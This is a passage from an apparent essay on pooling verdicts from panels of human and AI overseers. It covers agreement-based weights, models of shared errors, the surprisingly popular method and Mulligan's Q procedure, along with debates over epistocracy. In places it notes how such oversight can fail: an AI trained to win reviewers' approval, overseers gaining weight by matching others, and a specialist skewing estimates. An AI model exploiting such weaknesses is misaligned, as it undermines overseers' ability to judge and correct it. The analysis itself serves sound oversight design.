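The results differ partly because the small models varied more in ability than Kohli's judges did. The weakest small models were close to guessing, so they hurt the equal vote badly, and they were easy to spot because they rarely agreed with the others. Kohli's judges were all about equally accurate, so weighting them by agreement could improve the result very little, and any error in the weights could only make it worse.

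Shared errors probably explain the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had error correlations of 0.52 to 0.60 with each other, so they would have looked reliable for the same reason as B and C. But they were slightly less accurate on average than the other six judges, at 66.8% against 67.9%.

Agreement therefore works better for finding the weak members of a mixed panel than for ranking strong members with similar training. It is less useful to an organiser who has already screened the overseers.

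### Estimating the shared errors too

If shared errors are the problem, the model could include them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each pair of judges gets a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike, beyond what the correct answer explains. In the simpler version, this number is the same whatever the correct answer is, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for judges' tendency to vote alike. In the fuller version, the number varies with the correct answer, and the best rule also depends on which judges voted together.

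They tested both versions on six AI judges, who decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. None of the methods used known answers to set its weights. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Task | Equal votes | Weights that assume independence | Simpler pair model | Fuller pair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
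| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Weights that assume independence gained only one to three points over equal votes, while the fuller pair model gained another seven or eight. So an organiser can get much better results from some panels without knowing any of the correct answers.

An extreme case from the paper's theory shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose judges split about evenly on safe outputs but nearly all agree on hazardous ones, and their shared verdict is "safe" as often as "hazardous". Each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, and an ordinary weighted vote does no better. But a lopsided vote in either direction is a sign of a hazard, and an almost certain one with enough judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that even when every judge is better than chance, weighted votes can keep failing on a fixed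 share of items, however many judges there are.

The pair model doesn't work for the panel of A, B and C, because three agreement rates are too few to estimate three competences and a shared error. Six judges can vote in 64 patterns, which gives enough information to at least try to estimate the 43 numbers in the fuller model. That model also needs many items, and the results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 per task.

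The type of shared error matters too. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. The paper tried treating this as the effect of a tempting wrong answer that several models choose at once, but accuracy fell by about half a point. An organiser would need some questions with known answers to find out which description of shared errors fits a given panel.

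### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs no voting record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, and expected to be outnumbered. Since both groups predicted many yes votes, the actual share of yes votes was lower than the average prediction. The correct answer, "no", was therefore surprisingly popular.

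The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People who know these two figures, but not which world they live in, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so the answer must be no. A majority vote would say yes in both worlds.

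Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, including general knowledge questions, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. The method can also correct a shared bias, as it did with the artworks. Most people know that expensive art is rare and so guess low, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, an average art professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

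The method works less well when people have little idea how others will vote. On the general knowledge questions, most predictions were close to an even split, and the method made only 14% fewer errors than a majority vote. It also can't find an answer that the panel's evidence doesn't support, so a flaw that every overseer misses stays hidden. Someone who wants an option to win can also try to manipulate the result by predicting a low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and honest answers to discourage this.

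Small panels are a further problem because one reviewer's mistake can decide the result. Suppose the four generalists who accept the broken proof each predict that 95% of reviewers will accept it, and the specialist, knowing that the flaw is subtle, predicts 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% accept the proof, so rejection is surprisingly popular and the proof is correctly rejected. If the specialist had imagined the flaw, the votes and predictions could be exactly the same, and a sound proof would be rejected.

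*A Jury, Not an Electorate* also tested a version for AI models that works out each answer's expected popularity from how the models usually vote together. It was right on 69.1% of the questions, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote and 72.3% for agreement-based weights.

### Mulligan's Q procedure

Mulligan wants to give competent citizens more votes without an exam or an official list of correct political decisions. The proposal relies on a procedure called Q, which estimates each voter's competence from how everyone has voted in the past. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, who developed Q, describe it in *Beyond Condorcet* as a special case of the estimation loop that Dawid and Skene used. Q follows the same four steps, with two options and one competence estimate per voter.

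Q improves on an earlier idea of Grofman and Feld, who rated voters by how often they sided with the majority. Weighting votes by those ratings can change some of the verdicts, which makes the ratings out of date, so Q repeats the calculation until the ratings and the verdicts match. In simulations with long voting records and voters of widely varying skill, its accuracy approached 100%, compared with about 70% for a simple majority. However, the simulated voters made independent errors, the condition that suits Q best.

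Mulligan illustrates Q with seven voters whose competences range from 0.25 to 0.90 and who vote in 11 simulated elections. A simple majority gets six elections right and Q gets all 11, but Q's result depended partly on luck. Q's estimates for the other six voters match how often each of them agreed with the best voter, so Q in effect used the best voter's votes as the correct answers. That voter was right all 11 times, which someone with a competence of 0.90 manages only 31% of the time.

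Q rules out the reversed solution by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If one set of competences meets this condition, its mirror image can't, so the assumption is just strong enough to choose between them. Mulligan calls this a weak assumption, and for a large electorate it may be. That is less certain for a small panel reviewing the outputs of an AI trained to win reviewers' approval.

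Q is also vulnerable to shared errors. Its formulas multiply the voters' probabilities as if they were independent, so it would rate B and C just as wrongly as the pairwise formula does. Mulligan remarks that votes perfectly correlated with a despot's add nothing to a collective judgment, but Q can't detect such votes and rates voters who always vote alike as extremely competent. Mulligan also considers whether early mistakes could compound as the wrong voters gain weight, and replies that this would require the unanimity assumption to fail or nearly fail. That reply holds only if voters err independently. A, B and C easily satisfy the unanimity assumption, and the best of them still gets the lowest rating.

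Baharad and colleagues also assume that all voters want to find the truth. An overseer who cares more about influence than accuracy could gain voting weight by predicting how the others will vote and matching them.

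## Are overseers giving evidence or exercising authority?

Overseers give evidence when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on their votes, and exercise authority when their votes settle the question. Weighting overseers by accuracy is suitable only when they are giving evidence, because nobody can measure the accuracy of a verdict that has no standard outside the vote. The methods described so far, from log-odds weights to the Q procedure, assume that overseers are giving evidence.

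### Three roles for people who rate AI outputs

Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers give to raters, often without saying which one they mean. In the first, extension, raters answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers can overrule them freely. It makes sense to pick raters who think like the designers and to check them against the designers' own answers. Accuracy weights work here, as long as everyone understands that "accuracy" means agreement with the designers. There is also no circularity problem, because the designers can find the right answer to any item by judging it themselves. OpenAI's 75% screen for InstructGPT raters fits this role, and the company's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

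In the second role, a rater's judgment is evidence that gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It can be evidence about the world, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about public opinion. For facts about the world, the organiser wants raters who know the subject, and can score them on questions whose answers have been established independently. For public opinion, the organiser can use people who are good at predicting what others think and score their predictions against surveys. The organiser can also ask a representative sample for their own reactions, which can't be scored for accuracy.

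In the third role, authority, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are, not what they know. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. This requires a random or representative group and a developer that agrees to be bound. One objection is that raters can't have authority over the company that hires them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies with power over the government itself. This reply holds only if the company leaves the raters independent. If it screens out dissenters and then says the public decided, it is avoiding responsibility for its own choices.

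| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | Do accuracy weights make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Agreement with the designers' answers | Yes, as a measure of agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about the world | People who know the subject | Independently established answers | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion, from predictors | People who are good at predicting others' views | Surveys | Yes |
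| Evidence about public opinion, from a sample | A representative sample | Whether the sample matches the population | No |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Whether the selection and the vote followed the rules | No |

Raters can't serve as both an extension of the designers and an authority, because choosing them for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority needs. They can, however, give evidence and exercise authority at the same time. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. People have reason to accept a jury's decision both because juries tend to reach correct verdicts and because their members are randomly selected.

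### One panel, three questions

Suppose an organiser asks the same panel whether some code contains a flaw, whether most people would find a text offensive, and whether an AI system should be allowed to do something.

The code question has a correct answer, and sometimes anyone can show it by running the code and seeing it fail. If the organiser's answer key is wrong, an overseer can prove it. Performance weights therefore reward skill at finding flaws, though the estimation problems described earlier still apply.

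The question about offensiveness also has a correct answer, which a large enough survey would reveal. But weighting people by how often they agree with the majority can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a representative panel of 100 people, 30 of them from a minority group, report their own reactions to a text. All 30 find it offensive, and so do five of the other 70, so the panel's estimate is 35%. If the minority members have agreed with the panel's majority on 60% of past items, and the other members have done so on 90%, log-odds weights based on those rates are 0.41 for each minority member and 2.20 for everyone else. The weighted estimate is only 14%, because the minority members' reactions differed from the majority's, even though they reported them no less accurately.

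Screening out raters who disagree has a similar effect. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) argues that developers' training methods assume a single target, so developers enforce agreement among raters, which suppresses disagreement.

For the question about permission, an overseer's weight depends on who writes the answer key. Suppose two organisers write keys for the same 20 test cases and disagree on eight of them because one is more cautious than the other. An overseer who shares the cautious organiser's views scores 20 out of 20 on that organiser's key and 12 out of 20 on the other. Under the Bayesian weighting described earlier, the first score gives a weight of 3.04 and the second a weight of 0.37. An overseer who shares the other organiser's views gets the same weights in reverse. Each organiser would sincerely report that the weights from their own key favour the better judges.

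Even if moral questions have correct answers and one of the two keys is right, nobody can show which in a way the other organiser would have to accept. The scores therefore still measure agreement with whoever wrote the key.

The wording of a question can leave raters unsure which role they have. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne says this leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. Weighting those raters by how often they agreed with the others would favour those who read the instructions in the most common way.

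### Finding an answer or settling a dispute

Political theorists had already drawn a similar distinction, which Mulligan describes as the difference between collective decision-making and social choice. In collective decision-making, the members share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, like doctors who all want to cure a patient. In social choice, the members want different things, and the aim is to combine their preferences fairly into one decision.

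Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* describes the same two views of voting. On the first, votes differ because people's values differ, so voting should produce a fair compromise. On the second, held by the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory, votes differ because people misjudge the options, so voting should find the ranking most likely to be correct. Young shows that under suitable conditions both views lead to the same voting method, which helps explain why equal votes can seem to need no further defence. Performance weights, however, make sense only if some votes are mistakes, as the second view holds.

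An organiser can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the panel could be wrong. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who held that votes can be treated as evidence only if there is a standard of correctness independent of current consensus and of the votes. The code question meets this condition, and so does the question about offensiveness, since the panel could misjudge what the public thinks.

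Mulligan argues that a group moves from social choice to collective decision-making as soon as it agrees on a goal, even if that goal is "justice" with no further definition. This condition seems too weak for an overseer panel. Its members may all want the AI system to be "safe" and still disagree about how much risk that allows, and no test question will settle that disagreement.

People can also be wrong about their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which each voter tries to judge which option is best for them, and the correct group decision is the one that is best for most voters. Voters can be more or less competent at this, but it is hard to weight their votes by competence, because giving poor judges of their own interests fewer votes would also give those interests less weight. The Encyclopedia adds that a simple majority count ignores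 how much each person gains or loses.

### Weights chosen for representation

Raters can still be given unequal weights even if accuracy weights are ruled out. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, weighted raters to make them more representative of the US public. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as for citizens' assemblies, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population.

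Sana and colleagues describe two ways to use a lottery that selects a panel from a pool of people. In a Hard Panel, the organiser draws one panel and ignores everyone else. In a Soft Panel, the organiser keeps the whole pool and weights each person by their chance of selection. Suppose a pool has eight people under 50 and two over 50, and a panel of four must have two from each age group. Each younger person has a 2 in 8 chance of selection, and each older person is certain to be chosen. In a Soft Panel, an older person would therefore count four times as much as a younger one, regardless of how accurate either is.

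The two methods have the same training objective on average. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s judgments, $\pi_i$ is that rater's chance of selection and $k$ is the size of the panel, then

$$\text{average over all possible panels of } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{panel}} L_i \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{everyone}} \pi_i L_i$$

because rater $i$ is on the panel in a share $\pi_i$ of the draws.

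Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics and their preferences between chatbot answers. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters. They then trained versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on data from different sets of raters. To compare the models, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had helped write for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

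| Comparison, largest model | How often the first one's answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Soft Panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |
| Hard Panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against 230 raters whom PRISM marks as representative of the US | 57.6% |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. The Hard Panel led despite using only a tenth of the data, but representation probably doesn't explain all of its lead. The Soft Panel aims at the same mix of people and gained only two points. The researchers drew just one Hard Panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same amount of training, so the Hard Panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times and the full pool's model saw each one twice. The Hard Panel still came first when they shortened its training, but even then its model saw each comparison about 12 times.

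Even the two-point gain may not come entirely from demographics. Unlike the unweighted version, the Soft Panel also kept people who had made many comparisons from counting for more. The Hard Panel matched the US public on the quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

The test uses the panel as evidence about public opinion, since it checks whether training on one group's preferences produces answers that fit another group's principles. A panel with authority wouldn't need to pass this test. Sana and colleagues say that democratic legitimacy involves more than demographic representation.

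### Two judgments in one vote

Many oversight questions combine a factual estimate with a value judgment. Suppose a panel must decide whether an AI agent may install updates on a company's servers without approval. Each overseer estimates the chance of a serious outage in the next year and sets a limit on acceptable risk. They vote to allow it if their estimate is below their limit, but the organiser sees only the vote.

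Suppose a panel has four generalists and a specialist who has earned six times a generalist's weight by making accurate estimates. The organiser can apply these weights to the panel's votes, or can collect estimates and limits separately, average the estimates using the weights, and compare the result with the median limit. Using the median gives everyone an equal say on the value judgment.

| | Specialist tolerates more risk | Specialist tolerates less risk |
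|---|---|---|
| Generalists' estimate and limit | 3%, limit 1% | 4%, limit 3% |
| Specialist's estimate and limit | 2%, limit 5% | 1%, limit 0.5% |
| Equal votes | Block, 4 to 1 | Block, 5 to 0 |
| Performance-weighted votes | Allow, 6 to 4 | Block, 10 to 0 |
| Separate judgments | 2.4% against 1%: block | 2.2% against 3%: allow |

In the first case, the weighted vote allows the updates only because the specialist accepts more risk than the others. The specialist earned the extra weight by estimating risks well, but it also gives them more say over how much risk the company should take.

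The second case is odder, because separating the judgments overturns a unanimous vote. The reasons behind the votes make this easier to defend. The generalists voted to block because of an estimate that was probably too high, and the specialist because of a caution that nobody else shared. If the organiser told the panel that the pooled estimate was 2.2% and asked them to vote again, the generalists would switch, and the panel would allow the updates by four to one.

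Coyne also recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, with different raters and rules for each, and cites evidence that training on separate ratings works better than training on overall ones. Somebody still has to decide how much each dimension matters, but Coyne argues that a single overall rating involves the same decision and hides it. Although who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, Coyne would let representatives of the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or refuse to answer.

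Policy researchers sometimes ask experts only for factual estimates. The online tool accompanying RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* shows the effects that experts with different perspectives expect from each gun policy. Users can then apply their own values to these estimates.

### Can facts and values come apart?

A long-standing objection is that facts and values don't separate cleanly. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) discusses the science court, a proposed panel of judges who would rule only on disputed facts. Mazur imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. It is hard to show that something has no effect, so judges who require proof of harm would clear the juice and judges who require proof of safety would not, even if they read the evidence the same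 way. Choosing between those standards requires a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas takes the objection further. Philosophers widely accept that values properly influence which projects scientists choose and how they may treat human subjects. Douglas argues that scientists also need values in their reasoning, and that science can still be objective. Code reviewers face the same issue. If two reviewers both think there is a 30% chance of a flaw, one may report it because a security breach would do serious damage, while the other may let it pass because false alarms waste engineers' time.

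Asking overseers for the probability instead of a verdict removes that difference, but they still differ on other things, such as what counts as a flaw and how long to look for one. An organiser can settle some of these differences in the instructions, but probably not all.

*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a critical review of Douglas's work in Issues in Science and Technology, warns of the opposite danger, that politics will dictate how people interpret knowledge if scientists may read the evidence in a way that supports the action they favour. This is a good reason to separate judging the evidence from choosing the action as far as one can, especially on a panel with unequal weights, though it doesn't show that a clean separation is possible. In the second case above, the specialist could get the updates blocked by reporting an estimate of 3% instead of 1%, which would raise the pooled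 figure to 3.4%. Collecting estimates separately doesn't prevent this, but it lets the organiser later compare them with how often outages happened, which a bare vote to block would not. A specialist who skews many estimates will therefore eventually lose weight.

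## Is it fair or legitimate to give some overseers more votes?

Giving some overseers more votes is easier to defend than giving some citizens more votes, because overseers are appointed and had no prior right to a vote. But a test of competence can still favour people who share a bias, and whoever writes the test gains power over the panel's verdicts.

Both objections come from a long debate about epistocracy, a form of government that gives more power to people with more political competence. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe the standard case against it, which is that people can reasonably disagree about who is more competent, and that even a group that knows more may have biases that make its decisions worse.

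### Mill's case for unequal votes

The best-known defence of unequal votes is in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote and educated people to have two or more. When two people share an interest in a decision and disagree about it, one of them has to give way, and Mill thought it a greater injustice if that was the person with better judgment. With weighted votes, neither has to give way completely, because the less competent person's opinion still counts. Mill also feared that manual labourers, who would be the great majority of voters, would pass laws in their own interest, and he wanted the extra votes to guard against this.

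Mill thought wealth should not earn anyone extra votes, except as a stopgap. People could earn them through a degree, a profession, a few years' success in a skilled occupation, or an exam open to anyone, however poor. He also required that people with fewer votes be able to understand the reasons for the difference and see that they were fair, and that the people with extra votes never be able to outvote everyone else combined.

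That last condition would severely limit performance weighting. On the panel of four generalists and a specialist, it caps the specialist's weight at 4, and the specialist needs more than that to stop the broken proof. On Shapley and Grofman's panel of two strong and three weak members, the best weights let the strong pair decide whenever they agree, which Mill's condition forbids. Under that condition, if the two strong members have the same weight as each other, the panel reaches the same verdicts as it would with equal votes, and its accuracy falls from 92.7% to 87.7%.

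### Does knowing better make someone boss?

The main modern reply to Mill comes from the philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003). Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that political decisions can be right or wrong by some standard and that some citizens judge this more wisely than others, but objects to the inference that the wiser citizens should therefore have more power. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), Estlund says of the experts, "They might be correct, but what makes them boss?"

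Estlund's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody may have authority over others unless its justification is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one.
2. A view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Someone who objects to a system because it doesn't make them king has no qualified objection, but someone who doubts that the Pope is a moral expert does, even if the Pope is one.
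3. The justification for giving a group extra votes is that its members judge better.
4. For any group that anyone might propose, some qualified point of view can deny this.
5. So nobody can justify the extra votes in the required way.

The first premise is controversial, and Estlund offers no general account of which views are qualified.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, agrees that expertise alone doesn't give anyone power over others. A nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat but may not force you to eat it. Brennan argues instead that people who have to live with a high-stakes decision have a right not to have it forced on them by incompetent people, or by competent people who decide carelessly. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone, that person could rightly reject the verdict, even if it happened to be correct and the same jurors had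 judged every other case well. This argument only requires keeping incompetent people out of power, not putting experts in charge. Brennan thinks the same principle applies to voters, and suggests an exam that people would have to pass before voting.

Brennan accepts, again for the sake of argument, that reasonable people would dispute any such exam, and that this would make the exam somewhat unjust. But minimum voting ages are also somewhat unjust, since some 17-year-olds would vote more competently than some adults, and few people consider that a grave injustice. Enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries is much worse, and Brennan thinks universal suffrage is more like that.

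The comparison with juries is open to dispute. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection* (2019) argues that Brennan's objection fails on both possible interpretations, and that epistocracy would probably lead to worse decisions. Even if Brennan is right, his argument supports only a minimum standard. It justifies keeping people who ignore the evidence off a jury, but not giving the most perceptive juror three votes.

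### Could any voting system meet Estlund's requirement?

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), Mulligan argues that Estlund's requirement fails as an objection to epistocracy because it would rule out democracy too. Mulligan cites research by the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that voters systematically underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealings with foreigners. A reasonable person could conclude that such biases outweigh whatever wisdom a crowd has. Under Estlund's requirement, that doubt would be enough to reject equal votes, just as reasonable doubt is enough to reject extra votes for the educated.

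Estlund had already answered a similar criticism in 2009. He argued that a law giving some people more votes singles them out, so everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" A majority depends only on how people happen to vote, so equal voting singles out nobody and needs less justification. Mulligan denies that equal voting deserves this special status. He argues that people already live under officials they cannot vote out, and that if all authority needs a justification, the natural default is no government.

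Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that votes have to be either equal or unequal, so nobody can coherently reject unequal votes because of a suspicion that applies just as well to equal ones. Unequal votes also need not create a permanent elite, because people could have more influence on some questions and less on others. For example, judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more on education. An organiser who weights overseers separately for each subject is doing much the same thing.

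Estlund is right that unequal votes need a reason that equal votes don't, but Mulligan and Lippert-Rasmussen are right that a bare suspicion shouldn't defeat such a reason. The case for unequal votes therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the favoured group judges better.

### When competence comes with a bias

Estlund's own doubt about that evidence is known as the demographic objection. Education may improve people's judgment, but educated people may also have other traits that make it worse. Mulligan gives the example of a presidential candidate who knows international finance. That knowledge is useful, but a voter might suspect that people who acquire it on Wall Street tend to care less about social justice.

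One reply is to give the extra votes to a group of educated people with the same mix of races, classes and genders as the population. Estlund answers that the group could still contain unusually many people with a bias that nobody can measure, or one that nobody has thought of. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that education could just as well come with good traits, and notes some studies in which more educated people were less prejudiced.

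Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, strengthen the objection by treating it as a case of selection bias. They compare knowledge to statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, knowledge can improve everyone's judgment even if the people who have it judge worse than the people who lack it.

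Suppose 100 people judge whether incidents involving AI systems were serious. Half of them used to work for AI companies and tend to play incidents down. These former employees are also much more likely to pass a technical exam. The knowledge needed to pass makes anyone five percentage points more accurate, whatever their background.

| | Passed the exam | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for an AI company | 40 people, right 60% of the time | 10 people, right 55% of the time |
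| Did not | 10 people, right 80% of the time | 40 people, right 75% of the time |
| Everyone | 50 people, right 64% of the time | 50 people, right 71% of the time |

The exam measures something useful, but the people who passed are less accurate on average than the people who failed. Giving double votes to those who passed would lower the accuracy of the average vote from 67.5% to 66.3%. An organiser who knew about the problem could fix it by giving extra votes to equal numbers of passers from each background, since ten passers from each would be right 70% of the time on average. But this works only if the organiser has recorded the trait that matters.

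Ingham and Wiens describe two ways such traits become linked to competence. First, some people have better opportunities to learn, and the circumstances that gave them these opportunities also shape their opinions. Second, some people have stronger motives to learn. Committed partisans may learn the most about candidates because they enjoy confirming what they already believe, so a test of political knowledge would select partisans. The same could happen with overseers if the people keenest to study for an AI safety exam already have strong views about AI.

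The problem can arise even if the people who pass are not prejudiced. In one of Ingham and Wiens's examples, those who fail happen to lean towards the party that is better this time, for reasons unrelated to why it is better.

Ingham and Wiens conclude only that nobody has good reason to expect better decisions from the people who pass a test. They don't claim that equal votes would produce better decisions, so Mulligan's reply doesn't affect their argument. They think this is reason enough not to give those people more votes, since giving some people more power has no value in itself.

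Performance weighting gives some protection against bias that exams don't, because it scores overseers on how often they are right, and bias affects that. If the organiser scored the same 100 people on past incidents whose seriousness was now known, the former company staff would get lower weights despite their technical knowledge. But this works only if the test includes incidents where the bias matters. If all the test incidents were minor, people who play incidents down would score very well. Individual scores also understate the harm from a bias that many overseers share, since shared errors don't cancel out in a vote.

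### Insult and equal standing

Another objection is that giving some people fewer votes than others insults them. Mill thought people were right to resent having no vote, because it treats them as nobodies, but that only a fool would be offended that someone who understands a subject better has more say in it. Estlund also thinks the insult is not a good enough reason to reject Mill's plan.

Mill may have been too optimistic about how readily people accept such rankings. In the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues, pairs shared influence too equally even when the researchers showed both partners how well each was doing. People may also reasonably accept a low weight on one task but resent being called the panel's worst judge overall.

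A more serious version of the objection concerns equal standing, since equal votes can express the idea that nobody ranks above anyone else in running their common affairs. Mill thought equal votes taught citizens a false lesson by putting ignorance on the same level as knowledge. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions the opposing view that self-government is valuable in itself. Most people think adults should run their own lives even if someone else would make better choices, and a people may have a similar claim to govern itself.

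This argument is weaker for overseers, who are not governing themselves. A reviewer who checks whether an AI system's code is safe is deciding mainly for the people who will use it, and their interest in safe code matters more than the reviewer's interest in having an equal say.

Unequal votes may still have practical drawbacks. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that if people put more effort into carrying out decisions they helped to make, an elite's best decision may work out worse than a second-best decision made by everyone. Something similar could happen on a panel. If the specialist outweighs the four generalists together, their votes never change a verdict, and generalists who know this have little reason to read the proof closely. The organiser would then lose any useful comments they might have made.

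### The power to write the test

Whoever writes the test decides which abilities count, and therefore who has influence. Brennan concedes that this is a serious danger for voter exams. A party in power could use the exam to exclude its opponents, and interest groups would fight to control the agency in charge. The countries that most need better voters may also be the least able to run an honest exam. Brennan replies that citizens get angry about attempts to take away votes and might watch the exam more closely than they watch most government work.

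American history gives reason to doubt that unequal voting is fair or legitimate. Southern states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Estlund argues that, even setting aside their unfairness, one could reasonably think these tests made political decisions worse. Mulligan replies that they were never honest tests of literacy, because officials made them so hard that almost anyone would have struggled. That is a fair defence of honest tests, but it also shows how easily people in power can hide discrimination behind a reasonable-sounding standard.

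Even an honest exam involves contestable choices. Brennan imagines an election between a candidate who would help the economy but weaken civil liberties and one who would do the opposite. Someone who thinks civil liberties should decide this election could reasonably call economics irrelevant, even though it seems a sensible subject for the exam. Ingham and Wiens add that the exam's writers have biases, so people who share those biases may find it easier to pass.

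A company that tests the overseers of its own AI systems could similarly influence their weights through its choice of test outputs, even if every question is fair and every answer in its key is correct. For example, it could defend a test in which half the outputs are hazardous or one in which only 10% are. In the first test, the cautious overseer from the earlier example, who misses few hazards, gets slightly more weight than the lenient one, who raises few false alarms. In the second, the lenient overseer gets nearly three times as much weight as the cautious one.

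*Plural voting and political equality* (2018) describes a way to give some people extra votes without a standard of competence, by letting voters decide who gets them. A panel could do this by letting members pass votes to colleagues they trust. Nobody would control a test of competence, but the weights would depend on reputation, which Burgman and colleagues found to be at best a weak guide to accuracy.

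### From citizens to appointed overseers

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates two claims that people often confuse in debates about epistocracy. The first is that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts. The second is that experts should fill positions whose authority comes from something other than expertise. Viehoff rejects the first claim for politics, largely because citizens with different moral views won't agree on who the moral experts are. On the second, Viehoff holds that expertise is one reason to appoint someone but doesn't give them a right to the position.

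Overseers fall under the second claim. A panel's power comes from the company or regulator that set it up, and its verdicts would have the same force if other people filled the seats. Estlund's argument therefore applies much less strongly to them. Estlund is not even sure that one should object when appointed officials and judges have this kind of greater voting power.

An overseer with a low weight can still ask why other overseers' votes count for more, but the organiser can point to test results, provided the test was relevant and long enough. The overseer has lost nothing they were entitled to. For AI overseers, the objections about insult and equal standing largely disappear, since few people would say that a low weight wrongs a language model. The objections about shared bias and control of the test remain, especially if a company's own models are among the overseers.

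The people the AI system affects may have a stronger claim than the overseers. Elsewhere in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that anyone who has to obey a decision should be told the reason for it and have their opinion "counted at its worth". Estlund's requirement also protects the people subject to authority. If an AI system decides welfare claims, the claimants can reasonably ask who judged it acceptable and why those people's votes counted most.

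Brennan argues that the people affected by decisions have a right to competent decision-makers, so welfare claimants could object to equal votes if these let through more errors than unequal votes would. The strength of this right depends on the stakes and on whether people have a choice. It is stronger for a claimant, who can't choose a different welfare office, than for a chatbot user, who can usually switch to another chatbot.

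Better-informed overseers may also know less about what the affected people want. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, describes María Pía Méndez's argument that a well-informed but homogeneous group would lack reliable information about less informed citizens' preferences. This matters little when a panel is looking for a bug in code, but more when it is deciding which of a welfare system's mistakes are tolerable.

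Viehoff gives two further reasons for caution. Organisers may be poor judges of who is reliable, and the skills a position requires can change, so a rule meant to last decades should rely less on today's idea of competence than a choice that lasts a few years. AI systems change so quickly that even year-old weights may favour the wrong skills. Decisions can also get some of their authority from the equality of the procedure. If people accept a panel's verdicts because its members decide as equals, as on a jury, a panel with unequal weights could lose more in acceptance than it gains in accuracy.

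### Weighting overseers and choosing them

Most organisers already choose overseers by competence, even if they then give each one an equal vote. That choice leaves other people out altogether, which is a larger inequality than most weights create. Mill thought exclusion so much worse than a smaller vote that the two were not comparable.

The objections about bias and the power to write the test therefore apply to choosing overseers at least as strongly as to weighting them. In the example of the 100 people, giving double votes to those who passed the exam lowers the average vote's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while appointing only those who passed and giving them equal votes lowers it by 3.5 points.

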